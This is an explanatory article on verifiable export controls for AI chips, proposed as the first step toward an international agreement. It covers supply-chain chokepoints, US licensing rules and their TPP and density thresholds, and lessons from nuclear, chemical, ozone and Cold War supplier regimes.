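# Verifiable Export Controls on AI Chips as a First Step Toward an International Agreement

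## AI chips, export controls and the idea of a treaty that starts with suppliers

Verifiable export controls on AI chips are a proposed arrangement among the few states whose firms make advanced AI chips or the machines and parts needed to produce them. These states would allow exports only under conditions they had agreed on, and each would let the others check that it was complying. Supporters want this to be the first stage of a broader international agreement on AI hardware that other states, and eventually rival producers, could join.

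An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its output fits a large body of data. Running a model means using it once it is trained. Both require a vast number of simple multiplications, and an AI chip performs many of them at the same time. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American firm Nvidia first sold for computer games. Researchers now commonly measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", named after Nvidia's H100 GPU.

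Hardware appeals to treaty designers because it is easier to track than software. Anyone who has a finished AI model can copy the file, whereas chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Partly for that reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres.

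### From design to server

Nvidia designs its chips in California and pays other firms to make them. AMD, Google and Amazon, the other large designers, are American too. Their designs need a factory that can print them. Printing starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML says on its page *EUV lithography systems* that it is the only company with this technology. A factory needs both EUV machines, which print the most intricate layers of a chip, and older deep-ultraviolet machines, which print the rest. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, puts the price of the newest EUV model at about €350 million.

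Fabrication is the long sequence of steps that turns the printed wafer into working circuits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does roughly 90% of the world's fabrication of the most advanced chips. The wafer yields logic dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic.

A logic die can only work as fast as data reaches it, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Only three firms make HBM at scale: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix leads, with about 60–70% of the supply for Nvidia's Rubin generation, according to early estimates in techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory had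 grown to about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the memory into one chip. TSMC's process, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring with dense, short connections. Ordinary packaging cannot make enough of these connections for a modern AI chip. TSMC dominates this stage as well, so two of the critical steps are concentrated in Taiwan.

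The finished chip then goes into a server. Nvidia's contractors for this work include Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, according to its annual report of February 2026. A single system from Nvidia's Blackwell generation links 72 GPUs with 36 conventional processors and needs liquid cooling. Data centres connect many such systems, sometimes with hundreds of thousands of GPUs in total, so that they work as one computer.

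A production stage that so few firms can perform is a chokepoint, because a customer they refuse to supply has no product. Chokepoints differ in how much restricting them would disrupt other industries. Epoch AI found that the four American designers used only about 11% of leading-edge logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, because the same factories serve phones, personal computers and networking equipment. HBM and CoWoS packaging go almost entirely to AI, so suppliers could withhold them without stopping phone production.

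They also differ in how quickly a refusal would affect deliveries. Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies are made about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. If a customer had no stockpile, a refusal to package would stop its deliveries in about two months, and a refusal to make wafers would stop them in about four.

### How an export control works

An export control is a national law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. About 95% of American products need no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses*, a guide for exporters.

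The exporter must determine whether its sale needs a licence. It checks the product against a control list, then considers the destination, the buyer and the purpose. The International Trade Administration's *Export Licensing* explains that a licence may be required because of the item or because of who will use it and for what. For most commercial goods with possible military uses, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Department of Commerce. BIS regulations allow the departments of Defense, Energy and State to review any application. Each reviewing department makes its own recommendation to approve, deny or return the application without action, according to *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy for the item. Some applications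 are assessed case by case, while others face a presumption of denial, which means they are denied unless the applicant can show why they should be approved.

The United States began to control AI chips this way in 2022. In late August the government told Nvidia and its competitor AMD that certain chips would need a licence for China, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* recounts. Nvidia's affected chips were the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which added high-performance chips and computers containing them to the control list, required a licence to send either to China, and set a presumption of denial for most applications. The bureau cited China's military modernisation,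 nuclear weapons design and surveillance as reasons. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, to keep China from making the chips itself. Because TSMC makes American-designed chips in Taiwan, which could reach China without passing through the United States, the rule relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called this control "unilateral" and promised to replace it if a multilateral regime, meaning a group of states with a common control list, adopted controls of its own. A government can loosen a national control at will. The United States, for example, began to require a licence in April 2025 for the H20, a chip that Nvidia was selling to China, and granted some licences that August. Under a treaty, a government would have an obligation to other states, which could demand that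 it comply and complain if it didn't. Members would still apply the controls through national law, using the same licences and officials, but they could no longer change the policy without answering to their partners.

### Starting with the suppliers

The supplier-first proposal has three steps. First, the states that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, agree to sell listed items only under common conditions. They then open enough of their factories, records and shipments to inspection for each to verify that the others are complying. Once this arrangement works, they admit buyers and other producers that accept the same checks.

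The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement begins with the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, and other countries join later. A supplier ban instead begins with the countries that supply chips and leaves China out at first. Its main attraction is that it needs no early bargain between Washington and Beijing, but it has to work from the first day despite a large and capable non-member.

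Suppliers need to prove to each other that they are withholding sales, because refusing to sell is expensive and a competitor may take the sale. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in one quarter when the H20 licence requirement left it with unsold stock and purchase commitments. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American controls closed that market. A South Korean government that gives up trade on this scale will want to know that Micron is giving it up too.

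A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so an agreement among suppliers would not legally require non-members to stop making AI chips, declare them or admit inspectors. Members can still affect non-members in three ways.

Supplier countries in a treaty can deny a country outside it finished chips, memory, packaging services, lithography machines and the spare parts that keep those machines running. This works only for things that country cannot make itself or buy from someone else, and it does not affect chips already delivered.

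Members can observe the outsider through satellite images, trade records and human sources. This doesn't take away any of the outsider's chips, but it helps members estimate how much computing power it has. That estimate matters because a government that fears a rival is secretly getting ahead is likely to leave an agreement early.

Members can also penalise trade with an outsider through tariffs, sanctions or by refusing to buy its chips and anything it makes with them. Penalties make it costlier to stay out, though members lose trade as well. MIRI's draft permits trade and asset restrictions, among other responses, and allows targeted cyber or military action as a last resort. Even that would coerce the outsider without legally binding it.

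Public debate often uses the word "ban" for three different rules. Suppose a cloud company in a member state orders 10,000 AI chips. Under a ban on exports to non-members, the company can buy the chips without any checks, because they stay within the member states. It might then rent them over the network to a customer in a non-member state, unless the ban also covers remote access. Under a ban on sales to anyone outside a monitored system, the company must install the chips in a registered facility and accept checks on them, just as a foreign buyer would. Under a ban on production, the company can't buy the chips because no one is allowed to make them.

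Each of these measures requires different evidence. An export ban requires proof that goods were not shipped to certain destinations. Monitored sales require a record of every chip from the factory to its data centre. A production ban requires someone at the factory, or other assurance that it is idle.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) combine all three in one regime. Members track every new chip from fabrication to installation, deny by default any transfer outside the system, and halt production at any factory that nobody can track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this combination to be technically sufficient today to control new chips, since only a handful of firms would have to cooperate. But their analysis sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which a supplier ban has to deal with first. Members can halt a factory on their own territory, but can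 only withhold the machines and materials that a factory in China needs. A supplier ban therefore has to rely mostly on export and sales rules, and production limits become realistic only as producers join.

### What "verifiable" requires

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The confidence needed depends on the consequences a violation could have. A supplier ban is verifiable only if each side can detect a significant breach in time to respond, without relying on the other's word.

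The size condition means that the parties do not have to catch every stray chip, which would be impossible. A few dozen chips are not enough for a leading AI programme. But the parties have to agree on what quantity would matter and then show that their methods could detect it. That quantity may shrink as developers learn to do more with less hardware, so checks that satisfied everyone when the agreement was signed could later miss quantities that matter.

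How quickly members must detect a breach depends on how they plan to respond. If they plan to cut off supply, they have to detect the breach before the buyer has received all the chips it needs. An accurate annual audit could still come too late. Packaging begins about two months before shipment, so counting chips at that stage would give members some warning that a count at the data centre could not.

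Existing export controls are furthest from meeting the condition that neither side has to rely on the other's word. One government decides each licence using its own files. Even the American agencies that review licences lack easy access, through the Bureau's data systems, to everything relevant about the parties to a sale, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's account of a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress. A partner government in Seoul or The Hague sees even less. To satisfy that government, suppliers would need evidence it could test for itself, such as factory counts that its own inspectors can repeat.

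Whether the ban can hold against producers that refuse to join is more uncertain than whether members can check one another. China already has AI chipmakers, including Huawei. Nvidia argues that its exclusion from the Chinese market has helped competitors build up their customers and software. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling there, but its argument is plausible. A ban that speeds up the growth of a rival supply chain would weaken the chokepoints it relies on.

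It is also uncertain whether a ban that holds would lead to a broader agreement or block one. Scher and Thiergart expect export controls to make verification easier, because concentrating AI chips in fewer countries means fewer governments have to take part. But they also note that, at least in the short term, international cooperation may not be necessary if strong export controls and very strong security around AI models preserve the American lead. A government that believed this would have little reason to offer China a deal.

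## What earlier supplier controls and treaty trade bans achieved

The states that supply AI chips would first have to choose a type of agreement. They could write a treaty that restricts trade with outsiders, form a club that shares a control list without legal obligation, or ban only what they can observe from a distance. Governments have tried all three since the Second World War. Nuclear equipment is the closest parallel to AI chips, because it also has peaceful uses, comes from a few suppliers, and can be sold to a buyer who lies about its purpose.

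### Nuclear supply

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III.2, members may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

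The treaty did not define the equipment. From 1971 to 1974, fifteen actual or potential suppliers met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a definition. They produced a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards. According to a working paper by the Zangger Committee (2026), the members decided that their agreements would not be legally binding. Each sent the others a note promising to apply the list through its own export law. They also wanted the rules to preserve fair competition, since a supplier that demanded safeguards could lose the sale to one that did not. The committee now has 39 members, including China and Russia.

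On 18 May 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) traces the plutonium for the device to a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed and attached no safeguards to it, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives. France also sold nuclear plants, but it had refused to sign the treaty and did not sit on the Zangger Committee. American officials feared that other suppliers would ignore the trigger list if France offered the same goods without safeguards (National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, 2014).

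In 1975 the United States began meeting in London with six other nuclear suppliers it had invited: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and West Germany. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had chosen a small, discreet meeting over a large conference, and he promised France that the group would decide by consensus. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

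The group agreed within a year on a trigger list and guidelines for selling the listed items. Several members also wanted to sell only to countries under full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material and facilities in a country. France refused, so the group required safeguards only on what its members exported. A buyer could therefore open an imported reactor to inspectors and pursue a weapon at another site.

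The treaty came before the suppliers' group, which counts against using the group as a model for starting with suppliers. Western suppliers had tried to go first in the 1960s, when India was looking for a power reactor, but their talks ended without coordinated controls because France insisted on deciding case by case. By 1975 the suppliers had a treaty clause to build on and an inspectorate to which they could refer buyers, whereas suppliers of AI chips have neither.

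The group held no full meetings between September 1977 and March 1991. France still rejected full-scope safeguards and worried that developing countries would see further meetings as suppliers uniting against them. The new Carter administration cared mainly about stopping reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Pakistan was by then also pursuing a bomb by the other route, enriching uranium in centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had passed on centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company, in 1974, and took over the programme the following year.

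Khan's buyers looked for industrial parts that were missing from the trigger list. One was the inverter, an electrical device common in factories and lifts. Certain high-frequency models can drive centrifuges, and British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might want them. The group held no meeting where Britain could propose a common control. Britain settled on a licence requirement only in the autumn of 1978, and then approached eleven other governments one at a time. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have produced common controls on such goods. They might still have come slowly, because the Soviet Union was a member of the group and Britain was wary of involving it in its dealings with Pakistan.

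Khan's network had got around the controls as a buyer, and it later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of the components came from a workshop in Malaysia, a country that belonged to no supplier group. In 2004, after the network was exposed, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to maintain effective export controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction. Many states outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group now apply its lists to meet that duty. Supplier controls did lead to a broader obligation in this case, but only after almost thirty years and a serious failure of the controls.

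The group had already tightened its rules once because of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had used imported industrial goods in a secret nuclear programme. The group began meeting again, agreed on a second list for such dual-use goods, and in April 1992 made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear sales. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes two exceptions, for supplies essential to the safety of an existing reactor and for contracts made by 3 April 1992. France joined the NPT that August. Several suppliers, including the United States and Germany, already required full-scope safeguards under national policy, so the group's new condition mostly made common practice official.

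It is hard to show that the condition brought many countries into the system. Argentina and Brazil, two of the most important holdouts, agreed to inspections of all their nuclear material in December 1991, four months before the group adopted the condition. The end of military government in both countries pushed them to accept inspections, and national rules in supplier countries may have done so too.

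The group does not check whether its members follow the rules, and each member decides its own licences. When one refuses a sale, it informs the others, and any member that receives the same request consults it first. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to buy from another. The system depends on members trusting each other with sensitive information, and Reitmann reports that they share less as relations worsen. Members are also free to interpret the exceptions themselves. Russia used both exceptions to sell fuel and equipment to India between the late 1990s and 2007, and in 2004 China cited an old agreement to justify reactors for Pakistan. Other members objected that neither country's agreement contained a commitment to supply, but they could not overrule a national licence.

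In August 2008 the United States itself asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let India buy nuclear goods even though India refused full-scope safeguards (Kimball, 2008, *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*). The group adopted the exception by consensus on 6 September, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). India could import for its inspected civilian sites and keep its weapons. In return, it promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept wider inspection rights at the civilian ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the group's export guidelines.

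This widened the system, since India accepted inspections and export rules that it had long resisted. But critics whom Reitmann cites say that nuclear material continued to pass between India's civilian and military facilities. India also gained most of the commercial benefits of the NPT without joining it. The United States, which had founded the group in response to India's nuclear test, was the country that asked it to accommodate India.

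### Trade bans against non-members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Limits on members alone would have encouraged factories to move to countries that stayed out, so Article 4 restricts trade with non-members. The original wording, in *Article 4* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), gave members one year from the Protocol's entry into force on 1 January 1989 to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members. The import ban therefore began in 1990.

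The rule on exports was less strict at first. From 1993, the original article banned only developing-country members from exporting to non-members. Other members faced an accounting penalty, set out in the text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). The Protocol capped each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 these members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country with a cap of 100 tonnes that made 120 and exported 20 to another member would stay within its cap, but if the 20 tonnes went to a non-member, its consumption would count as 120. Members later replaced this penalty with a flat ban. The amended article that UNEP publishes forbids every member to export the original chemicals to non-members from 1 January 1993.

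The article also required members to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing them from non-members. Members also had to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible. A customs laboratory can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but it cannot tell how a circuit board was cleaned. AI services raise the same difficulty, because an AI model's output carries no reliable trace of the chips that produced it.

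A non-member could avoid the bans if the members found that it fully complied with the limits and had supplied data to show it. Later amendments extended the pressure to existing members by treating a state that had not accepted the controls on a newly listed chemical as a non-member for that chemical. Verification was modest by comparison. The Protocol has no international inspectors. Members report their production and trade, and trade in the chemicals requires import and export licences, according to the World Trade Organization's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. Members added the licensing requirement only in 1997, after smuggling had become a serious problem.

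The Montreal Protocol had about thirty members when it took effect, and by 2009 every member state of the United Nations had joined. Two explanations fit this growth at least as well as Article 4, the provision that advocates of trade bans often credit. The first is that chemical companies had found substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and some electronics firms saved money by changing how they cleaned their circuits. The second is the fund that members set up in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs. It had an initial $160 million, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined, above all China and India.

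The dates help to separate these causes. China and India knew about the trade bans from 1987 but joined only after members had agreed on the fund, China in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Both made their own CFCs and had large home markets, so a trade ban hurt them less than it hurt a country that imported its supply. South Korea, which joined in February 1992, is better evidence for the effect of Article 4, because its manufacturers exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, which a ban on products could affect. The trade clause probably persuaded countries that depended on members as suppliers or customers to join, while China and India needed money as well. Nobody can know how much the clause achieved alone, because the bans, the fund and the substitutes all arrived within about five years.

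The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, sets its trade limits by how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry needs it. It has three lists of chemicals, called schedules (Rautenbach and Kumar, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Schedule 1 contains substances such as sarin that have little or no peaceful use. Members may transfer these only to each other and only in small amounts. Both governments must notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention, at least 30 days before a transfer.

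Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which textile firms use in dyeing but which can also be used to make mustard gas. For the first three years, members could sell these to non-members if they obtained a certificate of the intended use. This gave industries and governments time to adjust before a full ban on such sales took effect on 29 April 2000. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene for plastics. Members may still sell these to non-members if the recipient government certifies who will use them and for what, and promises not to pass them on.

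The Convention opened for signature in 1993 and needed 65 ratifications to take effect. According to DJILP, a law journal in Denver, another 22 states ratified in the 180 days between the 65th ratification and the start date, so the Convention began with 87 members. It now has 193. Rautenbach and Kumar, who prepared their account for the OPCW, say that trade measures promoted membership, but they don't test that claim. The best evidence for it may come from the United States, which ratified less than a week before the Convention took effect. American chemical companies had lobbied for ratification, partly because they would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out. But states that joined before the start date also gained a say in setting up the OPCW, so trade may not have been their only reason to join.

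The trade limits did little to persuade governments that wanted chemical weapons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria stayed out for thirteen years after the Schedule 2 ban began, and joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside the treaty.

The OPCW also checks trade between members of the Convention by comparing what the exporting and importing governments each declare. The figures often differ because some shipments leave in December and arrive in January, officials confuse units of weight, and governments report mixtures differently. The OPCW then writes to both governments and asks them to resolve the difference. Members did not agree on what "import" and "export" meant for these declarations until 2008, eleven years after the Convention took effect. Comparing records can reveal a missing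 shipment, but members of a chip agreement would need common definitions from the start to distinguish diversion from bad bookkeeping.

### A ban that needed no inspectors

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom first tried to ban all nuclear tests. They failed, largely because they could not agree on how many inspections each side could carry out to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside through radioactive debris, sound waves and satellites. The treaty therefore created no inspectorate, and negotiators finished it within weeks.

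The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped its three founders from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and more than a hundred other states joined. It did not slow the founders' weapons programmes much. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and all the later tests were underground. A treaty that would ban every nuclear test followed only in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

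France and China refused to sign, and the treaty included no trade penalties that members could use against them. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. France continued until 1974, when it announced that it would move its tests underground. Australia and New Zealand had taken France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and protests had spread across the Pacific. The treaty may have strengthened the norm the protesters appealed to, but that took a decade. In the meantime, members could at least measure what the two countries were doing.

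A comparable agreement on AI hardware would restrict only what satellites and other outside methods can reveal, such as the construction of very large chip factories or data centres. It would be quicker to negotiate than a chip-by-chip system, but members could still upgrade the equipment inside an existing building without changing its appearance much, which would be the equivalent of underground nuclear testing.

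### Supplier clubs without a treaty

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It began work in 1950 without a treaty and had 17 members by the end. Each member could veto the others' exports of listed goods, as Stewart notes. The French officials who joined the nuclear talks in 1975 wanted to avoid creating anything like CoCom.

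CoCom delayed sales, but it relied on national authorities to enforce its decisions. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines suitable for making quieter submarine propellers. The paperwork described less capable machines, so the power to veto licence applications was of little use without inspections of the goods. The sale became known only after an insider reported it, when the Soviet Union already had the equipment.

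CoCom did not lead to a broader agreement with its targets during the Cold War. After the Cold War ended, its members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, reached consensus on one in December 1995. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, and it admitted Russia, formerly CoCom's main target. Its members share a control list and exchange information, but each decides its own exports, so a single member can no longer block another's sale as it could in CoCom. A single member can still stop the group from adding an item to the list.

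Russia has used this power since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the United States and its allies discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it, an idea WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reported as "Wassenaar minus one". So far they have worked around Russia without expelling it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found that a growing number of states, along with the European Union, adopted the blocked controls themselves in 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement still does routine work, and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) highlights updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes.

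The European Union has used such a workaround. Its common control list normally follows decisions of the international groups. On 23 May 2025 the member states confirmed that they had accepted commitments outside those consensus decisions, which allowed the European Commission to add EU-only entries, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The first batch covered quantum computers and chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An update that takes effect on 20 November 2026 extends the controls to some data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 and adds chipmaking equipment.

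This gives the EU a common rule without Russia's consent, but it took time. The first EU-wide chip entries came about three years after the American rule of October 2022, and the second batch will take effect seven months after member states accepted the commitments. The participants also have no joint way to verify what each other's exporters do. Allied controls on chipmaking machines have developed similarly, through parallel national rules.

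### Which conditions AI chips meet

Supplier controls have worked best when every important supplier took part. In the 1970s, France's refusal to sign the NPT was enough to make other suppliers hesitate. Controls on AI chips start from a stronger position because so few firms control each chokepoint. The difficulty is that Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations or the Wassenaar Arrangement, and China would try to keep it from signing any treaty. But Taiwan followed the Montreal Protocol's phase-out without being a party, and the IAEA has inspected its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. An exemption for compliant non-members, like the one in Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, would let other suppliers trade with Taiwan without requiring its signature.

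A control list also has to change as fast as the technology. The nuclear list omitted the parts that Pakistan was buying, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added chemicals to its schedules in 2019, 22 years after it took effect. Chip designers bring out new products every year or two, so a list that can change only by unanimous consent would soon be out of date. The founders could put the basic obligation in a treaty and let a technical committee update the thresholds by majority vote. Majority voting would matter even more if China joined later, because a consensus rule would let it block updates, as Russia can in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

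AI chips only partly meet the visibility condition. Outsiders can see a chip factory, but a shipment of chips is hard to detect because it fits in a lorry and gives off no radiation. The founders would therefore have to accept inspections of their own trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group never required such inspections, and CoCom had none when Toshiba's machines left Japan.

An agreement must also benefit the countries that join. Access to advanced chips would substantially benefit most countries, much as access to reactors and fuel did under the NPT, and these countries have no substitute. China, however, makes its own AI chips and has a large home market. It was in a similar position with CFCs in 1987, and the Montreal trade bans did not bring it in until other members also offered money. A supplier ban that offered China nothing would probably leave it outside the agreement.

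AI chips fall furthest short on the condition that the leading supplier keep to its own rule. The United States obtained the exception for India because it valued India as a partner and a market, and every other member of the group gave way. US chip policy has been no steadier, as the 2025 reversal on Nvidia's H20 showed.

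## Deciding what the ban covers: chips, parts, machines and rented computing

Once the suppliers have chosen a form of agreement, they have to specify what they will refuse to supply. They could restrict finished AI chips, the parts that go into them, the machines that make them, or remote access, in which a customer in another country uses chips over a network. The United States has come to restrict all four since 2022, so its experience shows how manufacturers and buyers respond to the wording of a control.

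### Speed, duration and ease of checking

A ban on selling finished chips takes effect with the next shipment. The buyer's existing chips keep working for years, so the buyer falls behind only as its rivals install newer ones. The ban matters until the buyer can get comparable chips from a domestic producer. Inspectors can identify a chip and test its speed, but they must track millions of objects small enough to carry by hand.

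A refusal to sell parts hurts a country that designs its own chips but cannot make everything that goes into them, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the clearest case. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that American controls on AI hardware concentrated on processors until December 2024. Samsung's large shipments to China that month show how a buyer that expects a restriction can stockpile HBM and keep its assembly lines running until the stock is gone. HBM has only three large makers, so members could audit the sellers fairly easily. They would also have to restrict HBM attached to cheap processors, since a buyer might remove the memory and reuse it.

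Restrictions on manufacturing machines work slowly. A factory that already has its machines can keep producing chips, and its output declines only gradually even if members also withhold spare parts and repairs. But the effect lasts longest, because a country that can't buy an EUV machine has to reproduce a technology that only ASML has mastered. Machines are also the easiest items to check, since ASML makes a few dozen EUV systems a year, each about the size of a bus, and its own engineers maintain them.

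Rented computing is the opposite case. A cloud company can close a customer's account in a day, and a restriction on renting covers chips that are already abroad. However, the restriction lasts only while every provider complies, and customs officers have no shipment to inspect. The evidence is in the provider's customer records, where a Chinese company may appear under the name of a subsidiary in Singapore.

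A supplier ban that has to work at once would need to cover both chips and remote access to them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but a Chinese company had little reason to smuggle chips that it could rent from a data centre in a nearby country. Such rentals were apparently legal as the US government then enforced the law. If the ban also has to matter in ten years, it would need to cover chipmaking machines too.

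### Measuring a chip

To restrict chips, members need a number that separates AI chips from the processors in phones and laptops. American and EU rules both use TPP, and the full formula is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because it counts this as two operations. Data sheets already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so anyone using a published speed can skip the doubling and multiply by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Many data sheets also advertise a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but TPP excludes it.

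For 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's published speeds give:

- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 only just met both conditions. About a month later Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, and in March 2023 it followed with the H800. Both chips did arithmetic as fast as the originals, but Nvidia had lowered their link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, which took them outside the rule.

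Slow links between chips reduce performance somewhat, because developers split a large model across many chips that must keep exchanging results. But engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or calculate while they wait for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the link-speed condition with one based on performance density (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, however slow its links, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92.

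The density test prevents manufacturers from evading the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a manufacturer cut an H100 design into four smaller chips and sold four times as many, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, and the buyer would get the same computing power. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, more than three times the density limit.

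The Bureau set a "gray zone" below these limits, in which companies had to notify it before selling a chip to China. The zone began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below the first threshold by 32 points of TPP and below the second by about 0.3 points of density. The table applies both rules to the five chips, using Nvidia's published speeds and die sizes.

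| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 thresholds | Licence for China, 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

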